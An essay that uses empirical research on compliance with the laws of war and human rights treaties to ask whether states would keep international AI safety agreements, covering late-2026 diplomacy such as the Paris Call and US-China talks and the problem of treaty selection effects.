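# What the compliance record of humanitarian law predicts for international AI safety agreements

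## What do these treaties require, and what would an AI safety agreement require?

International humanitarian law (the laws of war) consists of treaties and customary rules that limit how armed forces fight and protect people who are not fighting. Human rights treaties, in which a state promises other states to respect the rights of people under its own authority, developed alongside it after 1945. Governments have made both kinds of promise for long enough, and broken them often enough, that researchers can measure when governments keep them.

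AI safety agreements have no compliance record. The term here means agreements between states to limit, test or report on the development or use of advanced AI to prevent serious harm. So far governments have produced little beyond declarations and a plan for talks, so any prediction about whether states would keep a serious agreement has to draw on older ones. The laws of war are a natural comparison because they too require governments to give up things they may think they need for their security, and to make large numbers of other people obey.

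### The laws of war

The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 deal mainly with how armies fight. Their regulations on land warfare forbid soldiers to use poison, to kill an enemy who has surrendered, to declare that they will take no prisoners, and to pillage. Governments owed these duties to one another, much as in a contract. Under Article 2 of the 1907 convention on land warfare, the rules applied only between member states, and only if every state fighting in the war was a member. If one non-member joined the war, every state in it could be released from the rules. Article 3 made a government responsible for all acts of its armed forces, whether or not it had ordered them.

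The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect people who are not fighting or are no longer fighting: wounded and sick soldiers on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. A state that captures soldiers must feed and house them, may not coerce them into giving information, and must release them once active hostilities end. It must also let delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, visit them. The conventions omit the old all-or-nothing clause, so members owe these duties to each other even when a non-member has joined the war. They also ban reprisals against prisoners, so a government whose captured soldiers are starving may not starve its own captives in return. Virtually every state has ratified the four conventions. Article 3, which all four share, covers civil wars and binds rebels as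 well as governments, although rebels have not ratified the conventions.

Two Additional Protocols followed in 1977, the first for wars between states and the second for civil wars. The first extends protection to civilians who are not in the attacker's hands. It requires armed forces to aim only at military targets and to call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive relative to the military advantage. China is a party to both protocols. The United States signed them but has not ratified them, and India and Israel have not joined.

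These rules differ a good deal in how much judgement they leave to the people who must follow them. Whether guards shot a prisoner is a question of fact, but whether a commander expected "excessive" harm depends on what the commander knew and hoped for at the time, and honest lawyers can disagree about it. Drafts of AI commitments contain both kinds of rule.

### Human rights treaties

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) covers rights such as fair trials, free expression and freedom from arbitrary detention, and a companion covenant of the same year covers economic and social rights. Later treaties deal with discrimination against women (1979), torture (1984) and the rights of children (1989). In each treaty, a government makes its promise to other governments, but the people who benefit are mostly its own residents. The other governments that signed the treaty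 usually lose nothing when it breaks that promise.

The Convention against Torture requires its members to make torture a crime, to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory, and not to send anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds to expect torture. War and public emergency do not excuse torture. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights also bans torture without exception, but it lets a government suspend some other rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Under both treaties, governments report on their own conduct to committees of experts, who can question and criticise them but not punish them.

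### Ratification, compliance and treaty effect

A government usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which signals that it intends to join, and later ratifies, which formally accepts the treaty as binding. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate before ratifying, which helps explain why the United States signed the 1977 protocols but still has not ratified them almost fifty years later. Joint ratification means that both sides of a conflict have ratified the same treaty.

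Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason. Treaty effect is the difference between what a state does under a treaty and what it would have done without it. Suppose a state that has never tortured anyone, and never would, joins a ban on torture. It complies fully, but the treaty effect is zero. The selection effect is the error of crediting a treaty with good conduct, like this state's, that would have happened anyway.

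A little algebra helps here. Let *O* be the average number of torture cases per year in states outside the treaty, *M* the average in member states, and *M\** the average that the members would have had if they had stayed out. Then

*O* − *M* = (*O* − *M\**) + (*M\** − *M*)

The left side is the raw gap between outsiders and members. The first bracket is selection, and the second is the treaty effect. Researchers can count *O* and *M*, at least roughly, but they can't count *M\** because the members joined.

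Suppose governments outside the treaty average 100 cases and members average 20. The gap of 80 is entirely due to selection if the members would have had 20 cases anyway, and entirely due to the treaty if they would have had 100. Selection can also hide a treaty's benefit. Suppose the worst governments join to quiet their critics, and average 120 cases as members when they would have averaged 150 outside the treaty. Members then average 20 more cases than outsiders, even though the treaty prevented 30 per member. All of these members are still in breach, so a treaty can do some good even when compliance is poor.

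We need evidence to know how often states have kept the laws of war and whether ratifying them changed anything. The definitions only specify what that evidence would have to show. They apply unchanged to AI, where a laboratory that promises to do what it already does will score very well on compliance without changing its behavior.

### Four kinds of AI commitment

Proposals for AI agreements mix together several different promises, and there is no reason to expect states to keep all of them equally well.

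Limits or pauses on large training runs are the most demanding. Training a model takes a measurable amount of computing power (compute), which engineers count in arithmetic operations. States could promise that no company on their territory will exceed a set number without permission, or that nobody will start a run above it for some months. The rule is clear on paper, since a run is either above the number or below it, but a government would have to hold back technology it may be racing to get. At a press conference on 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied will not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

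Outside testing before release means that a developer lets people who do not work for it examine a model for dangerous abilities or conduct before the public gets it. The strength of this commitment depends on who picks the testers, how much access they get, and whether a bad result blocks the release. If a bad result does not block it, the developer must allow the testing but may still release a model that the testers found dangerous.

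Incident reporting requires a party to tell others when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. The party loses little capability by reporting, but it has the awkward task of disclosing its own failure, perhaps to a rival.

Bans on particular uses or behaviours of AI are closest in form to the laws of war. States might forbid letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon, or releasing systems that copy themselves onto other people's computers. Such a ban applies to every user at all times, whereas a training limit applies to a few very large projects.

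In all four cases the state makes the promise and, for the most part, a company has to carry it out. The Geneva Conventions have a milder form of this problem, because the soldiers who carry out a government's promise are in its chain of command.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

At the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could start by agreeing on safety measures,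 a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. These proposals cover testing and reporting but leave open whether to limit training. A Secretary-General can propose such a framework but cannot make states join it.

Two weeks earlier, a smaller group of governments and companies had signed a text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, produced at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November. Published lists of the signers differ slightly. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but has only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. Neither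 list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although Stanciuc noted that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Some of the commitments sound firm but require little. Developers promise to disclose the known risks of their models and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that changes nothing could plausibly claim to comply. All signers commit to strict compliance with safety standards, but national authorities establish or recognise those standards, so their content depends on what each country has already decided to require. The signers also see value in sharing timely information about incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The firmest promise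 is probably that developers will have mechanisms to stop model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The declaration's text on Government.nl gives no deadline or common limit on risk. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. That seems fair, but the vagueness would be a problem even if a court could apply the text. Because it is a declaration and not a treaty, parliaments also have nothing to ratify. The companies that sign may be the ones that would have complied anyway, since a company that already invites outside testers gives up very little by signing.

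Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more specific proposal for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier laboratories would have to assess risks, undergo outside testing and host evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and laboratories would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, for instance by imposing costs that only the largest can bear. This objection could be correct even if the rules reduced the danger. Amodei's plan is for national law, which an international agreement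 could copy but which would not by itself bind laboratories in other countries.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any agreement on frontier AI, have made an arrangement between themselves. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, printed together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The sentences announcing the channel don't define an incident or set a deadline for notifying the other side. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) judged that the summit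 had produced no major breakthroughs, but noted that some experts still thought such steps important for keeping problems from escalating.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that Washington expected to exchange best practices with Beijing for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices would not commit either country to testing its models. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because they might cause the United States to lose its lead, according to the same article.

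Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

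It is hard to tell how much Trump and Xi agreed on. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much smaller class. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The rivalry had not eased either. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

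The two governments have a channel for incidents and a loosely worded rule about one military use, and they intend to share information about testing. They have not announced any limit on training.

### Autonomous weapons are a separate matter

The Shenzhen understanding is close to a different body of rules, those that govern autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a human choosing each one, and the laws of war already apply to anyone who uses them. A commander who deploys one must still spare civilians, and the first 1977 protocol requires its members to review every new weapon for legality before they adopt it. New rules on autonomous weapons would add to humanitarian law. An AI safety agreement would instead mostly govern what companies do in peacetime, and the people at risk would include those of the country developing the AI.

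Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres made two separate requests at the Security Council on 24 November. He asked for common baselines and verification methods for frontier AI, and for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

The weapons talks are slightly further along. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the conference did not decide whether it will be binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules.

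## How well have states kept the laws of war, and does ratification matter?

States have a mixed record of keeping the laws of war. The political scientists James Morrow and Hyeran Jo scored how states behaved in wars from 1900 to 1991, and rated compliance as full or high in almost three-quarters of the cases for which they had evidence. It is much harder to tell whether ratification contributed to this. Morrow found that it sometimes did, but researchers who counted civilian deaths found no benefit.

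### How Morrow and Jo built their dataset

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes a dataset of twentieth-century wars between states. Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one issue in one war. French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and German treatment of French prisoners is another. The nine issues are aerial bombing, armistices and ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, treatment of civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war, and treatment of the wounded.

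Morrow explained the method in more detail in draft book chapters he presented at New York University in the *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*. He and Jo took every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, when a foreign expedition invaded northern China, to the Gulf War of 1991. They split each war into pairs of enemies and dropped the pairs that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria in the First World War. They also merged states that fought under a single command, so Portugal's troops in that war count as part of Britain's.

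For each case they gave one score from 1 to 4 for how bad the violations were and another from 1 to 4 for how often they happened. Multiplying the two gives a number from 1 (no violations) to 16 (many major violations, so frequent that the state was ignoring the rule). A 12 is worse than a 6, but there is no reason to think it is twice as bad, so Morrow grouped the numbers into four levels:

- Full compliance means no known violations.
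- High compliance means that the state committed only minor violations, or committed major ones infrequently.
- Low compliance means that major violations were common, but the state had not abandoned the rule altogether.
- Noncompliance means many major violations on a massive scale.

Morrow and Jo also recorded whether soldiers had acted on their own or on the state's orders, how clearly the acts broke the law, and how good the evidence was. They judged conduct against the most recent text on each issue, even for wars that came before it, and they used drafts where no treaty existed. So a state could score badly on aerial bombing although, by Morrow's account, no treaty on it was in force in any of these wars. (The first 1977 protocol does restrict attacks on civilians from the air, but it came late in the period.)

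Morrow and Jo's biggest problem was missing evidence. People who commit atrocities tend to hide them, and governments accuse their enemies of atrocities that never happened. Morrow and Jo preferred books that historians wrote decades later, after someone had sorted the true accusations from the false ones, but for some obscure wars they had only a single sentence of evidence. Sometimes they inferred conduct from a statistic. For instance, they had no detailed accounts of how Serbia treated its Austro-Hungarian prisoners in the First World War, so they relied on the prisoners' death rate, which was more than two-thirds.

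Morrow's data include default scores for cases with no evidence. For the treatment of civilians, prisoners and the wounded, the default assumes that soldiers occasionally committed major violations, against state policy, because Morrow thinks this happens in even the best disciplined armies. For chemical and biological weapons, the default is full compliance, on the assumption that other researchers have studied these weapons so thoroughly that they would have reported any use. Morrow ran his main regressions with and without the defaults, and also with more weight on the better documented cases. The broad patterns held each time, which is reassuring about gaps in the evidence, although these checks can't correct for atrocities that nobody recorded.

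### What the scores show

Morrow's draft gives the distribution of compliance for 947 cases, excluding declarations of war and all default scores except those on chemical and biological weapons. States complied fully in 41% of these cases. Compliance was high in 32% and low in 21%, and 6% were noncompliant.

The labels make compliance look better than it was. In 266 of the 306 cases of high compliance, the state committed major violations, though infrequently. Counting these along with the cases of low compliance and noncompliance, states committed major violations in 55% of the 947 cases.

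Chemical and biological weapons also account for much of the 41%, with about 170 of the 385 cases of full compliance, going by the draft's tables. Morrow and Jo assumed that any state could have acquired such weapons, so a state that never had any counts as fully compliant for not using them. Without this issue, the share of full compliance drops to a little under 30%. Some governments did hold back weapons they possessed, but others complied without having to change their behavior.

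From best to worst average compliance, Morrow's ranking of the issues is:

1. Chemical and biological weapons
2. Armistices and ceasefires
3. Conduct at sea
4. Aerial bombing
5. Cultural property
6. Treatment of the wounded
7. Prisoners of war
8. Treatment of civilians

At one end of the list, at least one side broke the rules on chemical and biological weapons in 23 of 102 pairs of enemies. At the other, at least one side broke the rules on civilians in 88 of 90, although the default scores inflate this figure somewhat. In the middle of the list, the differences between armistices, conduct at sea and aerial bombing are too small to be statistically significant in the technical version of the chapter, *Morrow Supplemental Reading* (2016). Morrow attributes the ranking to how much room the rules leave for individual soldiers to break them.

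Compliance depended more on the issue than on anything else Morrow measured. Expected compliance is about one full level lower for the treatment of civilians than for chemical weapons, for instance low rather than high. There is therefore no single answer to whether states keep the laws of war, and the same is probably true of an AI agreement that combines a training limit, a testing rule and a duty to report incidents.

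### Does ratification go with better conduct?

A simple comparison suggests that ratification barely matters for compliance. States that had ratified the relevant treaty complied fully in 41% of cases, and states that had not ratified it did so in 40%. Compliance looks a little better when both sides had ratified. It was low or absent in 23% of those cases, against 30% of the others.

This comparison could hide a real effect, though. States ratify treaties on some issues more than on others, and compliance differs between issues for reasons other than ratification. A state may also break a rule because its enemy broke it first. Morrow therefore used a regression to estimate how conduct varies with ratification, controlling for the issue, the enemy's conduct, the balance of power, the intensity of the war, which side started it and which side lost.

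The method, ordered probit, suits outcomes in ranked levels. It places each case on an unobserved scale of misconduct and estimates how far each factor moves the case up or down. A case has to move about 1.3 to 1.5 points to cross one of the middle levels. The table shows the estimates from Morrow's technical chapter. Higher numbers mean worse conduct, and the baseline is a non-democratic state that has not ratified.

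| | State has not ratified | Only this state has ratified | Both sides have ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.67 | −0.50 | −1.21 |
| Other state | 0 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

A democracy that has ratified scores 1.16 points lower than one that has not, which is most of a level. For other states the difference is a negligible 0.01, and they behave better only when the enemy has ratified too. The figures for joint ratification should be read cautiously because they leave out retaliation. Morrow himself warned against overinterpreting them, and his graphs show little difference between joint ratification and its absence when the enemy fully complies with the rules.

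*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) also reported that ratification predicts restraint in democracies but makes no difference in other states. In his later book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014), Morrow concluded that ratification by both sides strengthens compliance and retaliation in kind.

I would trust the result for joint ratification more than the result for democracies if it weren't for the raw figures on retaliation below.

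Morrow's theory predicts an effect of joint ratification, but it makes no prediction about democracies. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, the legal scholar Adam Chilton objected that Morrow began his analysis by separating democracies from other states although nothing in his theory chapter called for it. None of the seven questions at the start of Morrow's (2014) chapter *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* concerns democracy. A pattern that nobody predicted can still be real, but it is more likely than a predicted one to be an accident of the data.

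### Ratification as a signal of intent

Morrow argues that ratification matters because it signals what a government intends to do. In his data, signing a treaty without ratifying it had no significant effect on conduct. Japan, for example, signed the 1929 convention on prisoners of war but never ratified it, so it counts as a non-member in the Second World War. The results for reservations, by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty, partly fit this explanation. Non-democracies committed somewhat more violations if they had lodged a reservation, but democracies did not.

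If ratification only reveals what a government already meant to do, the better conduct of democracies that ratify is a selection effect. But when both sides ratify, each side's signal may also change how the other behaves. In Morrow's game-theoretic model, a government that expects its enemy to keep the rules has more reason to keep them itself. The treaty could therefore cause part of the difference in compliance between states that ratified and states that didn't, but his regressions can't measure how much.

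The worst performers in the table are democracies that have not ratified, partly because of aerial bombing. No state could ratify a treaty on bombing, so every democracy counts as unratified on that issue, and democracies ran most of the large bombing campaigns against civilians. When Morrow dropped the bombing cases, the excess misconduct of unratified democracies shrank by about a third. *Restraint or Propellant?*, an article on wars between states from 1900 to 2003, also found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants.

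Excluding the bombing cases also weakens the evidence that ratification restrains democracies. The extra effect of ratification in democracies remains statistically significant when Morrow gives more weight to the better documented cases, but not when he weights all cases equally. Some of the apparent benefit of ratifying therefore comes from comparing democracies' conduct on issues covered by a treaty with their conduct in bombing, where there was no treaty to ratify.

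### Retaliation and clear rules

Enemies tend to comply to a similar degree. In more than 90% of Morrow's cases, the two sides' compliance differed by no more than one level. Each side's conduct followed the other's more closely when both had ratified. According to a footnote in Morrow's draft, responses to violations under joint ratification were 26 to 43% stronger than when neither side had ratified, and 117 to 162% stronger than when only the responding state had. The main text gives the overall range as 28 to 162%.

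These estimates come from regressing one side's conduct on the other's, which exaggerates the reaction if each side reacts to the other. To address this, Morrow replaced the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction based on facts such as its type of government. Joint ratification still roughly doubled the response. In the raw data, however, the average gap between two enemies' compliance was half a level whether both had ratified or neither had, so the finding depends on the regression having the right controls.

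Stronger retaliation helps only if the prospect of it deters governments from breaking the rules; otherwise it makes wars worse. Morrow found that pairs of enemies whose conduct matched more closely also tended to comply better overall, which is evidence for deterrence. But he could not tell how often deterrence had worked, because two sides that both kept a rule may not have wanted to break it.

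In the raw averages, the two sides' combined conduct was worst when only one had ratified. In the regression, however, it was slightly better when one side had ratified than when neither had. The raw averages alone would be a poor reason to tell a government to wait for its rival before joining a treaty.

Morrow's draft is inconsistent on whether clear rules work better than vague ones. It first says that legal clarity has little real effect on how strongly states respond to violations, and later that states respond more strongly to clear violations. In his estimates, states did respond more strongly to clear violations than to disputed ones where at least one side had not ratified. They did not where both sides had ratified, but that comparison includes only ten cases of disputed violations, and in all ten both sides' compliance was full or high. Morrow advised placing little weight on it.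 His data therefore give some support to clear rules where the two sides don't share a treaty, but almost no information about whether clearer wording makes a shared treaty work better.

### Studies that count dead civilians

In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco asked a narrower question, whether treaty members deliberately kill fewer civilians. They examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions do. This held for democracies that had joined and for wars in which both sides were members, the two situations in which Morrow found that ratification was associated with restraint.

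The kind of war did predict killing. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against insurgents, long wars and wars for expansive aims such as conquest. Valentino and colleagues argue that governments kill enemy civilians when they think doing so will force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. On this view, a treaty that does not change those incentives will not protect civilians in the wars where they are in most danger.

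Bussmann and Schneider (2015), in *A porous humanitarian shield*, studied civil wars using counts of civilians whom governments and rebels killed deliberately. According to their summary for the political science website Good Authority, the analysis covered 72 countries from 1989 to 2004. Civilian deaths rose slightly as the years passed after a government ratified, and killings by rebels rose too. They concluded that governments forget the rules unless somebody regularly reminds them.

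The ICRC seemed to make no difference either. Countries with a permanent ICRC delegation had no fewer attacks on civilians than countries without one, and its seminars on humanitarian law for soldiers and police did not reduce attacks. Its public appeals did not reduce the killing in the following weeks. During the war in Bosnia it voiced concern 13 times, 11 times mildly, and it tended to speak only after a massacre.

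That last detail is a reason for caution about the rest. If the ICRC sends delegates to the most dangerous wars, countries with a delegation would have more killing than others even if the delegates saved many lives. The same level of killing in both groups could therefore hide a benefit. The study gives no reason to be confident that ICRC visits protect civilians, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

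The finding on ratification has a similar difficulty. Nearly every state had ratified the 1949 conventions by the 1990s, so the number of years since ratification mostly distinguishes early members from late ones. Comparing them can show that an old ratification offers no more protection than a recent one, but not how governments would have behaved with no convention at all.

### Why the studies disagree

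Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. Morrow's regression gives each of eight issues its own average level of compliance, but it estimates a single effect of ratification for all of them. That effect could be positive overall because ratification improved the treatment of prisoners or conduct at sea, even if it did nothing for civilians. Valentino and colleagues looked only at the treatment of civilians, which ranks last among Morrow's issues, so both results could be correct.

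The scales also differ. Morrow's top score of 16 covers any state that committed many major violations on a massive scale, whether it had thousands of victims or millions. A death count separates those cases and gives enormous weight to the few largest campaigns. A treaty that made ordinary armies somewhat more careful would improve Morrow's scores but might not noticeably change a death count, because the worst governments account for most of the deaths.

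Deaths are also an imperfect measure of compliance. Christoph Dworschak and Hyunjung Park (2024), in Articles of War's *Beyond Compliance Symposium*, describe errors in both directions. Some attacks that kill civilians are lawful, and researchers working from news reports may wrongly count them as violations. Counts of deliberate killings also miss injuries and the deaths of civilians killed by accident because a commander failed to take the precautions the law requires.

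The two counts of deaths cover different sets of acts. Dworschak and Park note that Valentino and colleagues included indirect killing, such as starving a besieged town, but only by states. Bussmann and Schneider's source also covers rebels, but only direct killing. By either count, a government that switched from massacres to smaller or less direct abuses to protect its reputation would appear to have improved.

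The kind of war matters at least as much. Morrow found restraint in states of every type when both sides had ratified, which cannot happen in a civil war because rebels do not ratify treaties. A government may also see less to gain from restraint if it doubts that the rebels can control their fighters. Bussmann and Schneider's results therefore do not refute Morrow's, but they show that his results give little reason to expect restraint in wars where only one side is a state.

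Some of the remaining gap between Morrow's findings and those of Valentino and colleagues may arise because Morrow separates restraint from retaliation. If joint ratification makes governments behave better while the enemy keeps the rules and hit back harder once the enemy breaks them, his regression would show both effects. In a count of deaths, the two could cancel out, with fewer killings in some wars and more in others. Morrow's raw comparison, in which members and outsiders comply fully about equally often, is fairly close to what Valentino and colleagues found.

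The evidence that ratification protects civilians from deliberate killing is weak. But large campaigns of killing are rare and vary so much in size that a modest benefit would be hard to detect, so a null result doesn't prove that ratification has no effect. There is better evidence that ratification improves compliance with the laws of war as a whole, but it comes mainly from one dataset and depends on statistical adjustments.

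### When nearly everyone has ratified

The most famous illustration of Morrow's theory is how Germany treated its prisoners in the Second World War. About 4% of captured Western soldiers died in German camps, compared with 57% of Soviet ones, according to figures Chilton takes from Morrow's book. Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. This fits the theory, but Germany was also fighting a war of conquest and racial extermination in the east, and Soviet ratification seems unlikely to have saved most of the three million who died. Morrow considered cultural explanations for the treatment of prisoners and rejected them in favour of reciprocity.

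This comparison would be impossible today because hardly any states remain outside the treaties. Chilton counts 196 states in the 1949 Geneva Conventions. He argues that if ratification matters because it reveals a government's intentions, it becomes less informative over time. A government that took power last year may have inherited a ratification from 1950, which is no evidence of its own plans. He also worries that a theory about wars between states may explain less about this century than about the last, because most wars are now civil wars.

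Contrary to much advocacy, Chilton also argues that if Morrow is right, it would be a mistake to strong-arm countries into ratifying new treaties, because their ratification would then reveal less. He suggests that activists might do better to push for negotiations on new subjects, such as drones and cyberattacks, where governments have to show which limits they would accept.

### An AI treaty that states are pressed to sign

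Pressure to ratify can make ratification a weaker sign that a government intends to comply. Suppose that 40 of 100 governments intend to keep an AI treaty. Without pressure, 36 of them ratify, along with 12 of the other 60. Then 75% of members (36 of 48) intend to comply, compared with about 8% of non-members (4 of 52). Now suppose a diplomatic campaign persuades all 40 willing governments and 57 of the unwilling ones to ratify. The share of members that intend to comply falls to 41%, almost the same as the 40% share among all governments.

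The campaign in this example doubled the membership, but the number of governments that intend to comply stayed at 40. It would still be worthwhile if membership changed what the reluctant governments did, for instance by obliging them to let outside testers examine their companies' models. So the case for pressing states to join has to rest on obligations like that one, not on the hope that any government that ratifies intends to comply.

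UN Secretary-General Guterres has requested a framework within a year. A short deadline and a wish for broad membership both favour a text that reluctant governments can sign without committing to much. Joining the Paris Call took even less, because governments only had to sign it. In Morrow's data, signing without ratifying did not predict compliance, so the list of signers is weak evidence of what those governments will do.

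American ratification would probably be evidence of American intentions, because the Senate would have to approve it. In Morrow's results, though, ratification by a state that is not a democracy predicted no restraint unless the other side had ratified too. If that holds for AI, a treaty that only the United States or only China ratified would do little to reassure anyone about China, so joint ratification would be the goal. But Morrow's evidence comes from enemies at war who could usually answer a violation in kind, and two governments racing to develop AI may not be able to.

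The negotiations may be informative even if they produce no treaty. On Chilton's reasoning, Trump's opposition to global regulation at Shenzhen revealed more than an American signature on a vague text would have. It would also make sense for an AI treaty to require governments to renew their commitment every few years, since a promise about AI could become outdated much faster than one about prisoners. Whoever was in power would have to decide again at each renewal, and a government that let its membership lapse would warn the others by doing so.

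## Do human rights treaties change how governments treat their own people?

On average, ratifying a human rights treaty has no effect that researchers can reliably detect. They have found gains in women's rights more often than in freedom from torture, and one study found that the Convention on the Rights of the Child raised vaccination rates. But the results often depend on the method used, and several early studies found that countries that had ratified a treaty behaved worse than expected.

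Human rights treaties are a hard test of whether legal promises change conduct, because nobody outside the country has much reason to enforce them. In Morrow's data on wars, each side's conduct tended to follow its enemy's, so a government that mistreated prisoners put its own captured soldiers at risk. A government that tortures dissidents runs no such risk, because its neighbours would gain nothing by torturing their own dissidents in reply. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) contrasts this with trade agreements, where a country that breaks the rules can expect its partners to retaliate. If ratifying human rights treaties improved conduct, that would be strong evidence that a legal promise can work without retaliation.

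### The early studies

Oona Hathaway, a legal scholar, assembled nearly forty years of records for 166 countries on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. In the raw figures, countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than those that had not. She then estimated whether ratifying countries did better than one would expect from their record the year before, their wealth, their level of democracy, their wars and several other conditions.

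With these controls, the members' advantage disappeared, and no treaty was reliably associated with better conduct across all countries. Members of the Genocide Convention and the Convention against Torture had worse records than expected, although each result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. For the regional treaties in Europe, Africa and the Americas, several significant results linked membership to worse conduct and two linked it to better conduct, but neither favourable result held when the model was changed.

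The most democratic countries did somewhat better. Those that ratified had better records than expected on genocide, on the number of women in parliament and, if they had also let individuals complain to a UN committee, on civil liberties. But full democracies that joined the torture convention had more recorded torture than expected, so Hathaway's results don't support a simple rule that treaties work in democracies.

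Hathaway's explanation was that ratification lets a government take a public position while giving up little. When hardly anyone checks what happens afterwards, other countries reward the position, and the government faces less pressure to make difficult reforms. She did not claim that treaties cause abuse. Governments with worse practices may have been more eager to ratify, or monitors may have known more about countries that had ratified.

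Two researchers repeated the test in 2005 on 153 states from 1976 to 1999, using a five-point scale of political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. States that had ratified more of the six main UN treaties were more repressive than expected, and the same was true for five of the six treaties individually. But when the researchers gave each year its own baseline, the estimated association halved and was no longer statistically significant. They could not tell whether ratification had encouraged repression or had failed to stop governments that were already becoming more violent. Some of the treaties, such as the one on racial discrimination, are only loosely related to the abuses on the scale.

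Another analysis from 2005 helps explain why the averages are discouraging. It followed changes within each country and let the effect of ratification vary with the kind of government. In a complete autocracy whose citizens had no ties to international campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations, joining the torture convention was associated with more abuse. The estimate shifted towards less abuse as a country became more democratic and its citizens had more of these ties. The average across all countries can therefore be close to zero even if ratification matters in many of them.

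Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost*, studied highly repressive states and found that human rights treaties mostly had no effect there. For some rights, though, democracy may make no difference to a treaty's effect. Hill and Watson, in *Democracy and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties*, built a new measure of women's rights and found that the effect of the 1979 convention on discrimination against women did not depend on how democratic a country was.

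### When monitors become stricter

Most scores for torture and political killing are based on annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Both organizations have more information than they had in the 1970s, and they count more kinds of treatment as abuse. The political scientist Beth Simmons made this point in OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?*, noting that acts monitors regarded as torture in 2015 might not have appeared in a report for 1975.

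Stricter monitoring can make recorded abuse rise even when actual abuse falls. Suppose abuse in a country falls from 1,000 cases a year to 800, while the share that monitors record rises from 30% to 60%. Recorded abuse rises from 300 cases to 480. Because countries rarely leave a treaty after joining, their years as members are the later ones, which monitors judged more strictly. Ratification can therefore appear to make abuse worse while conditions improve.

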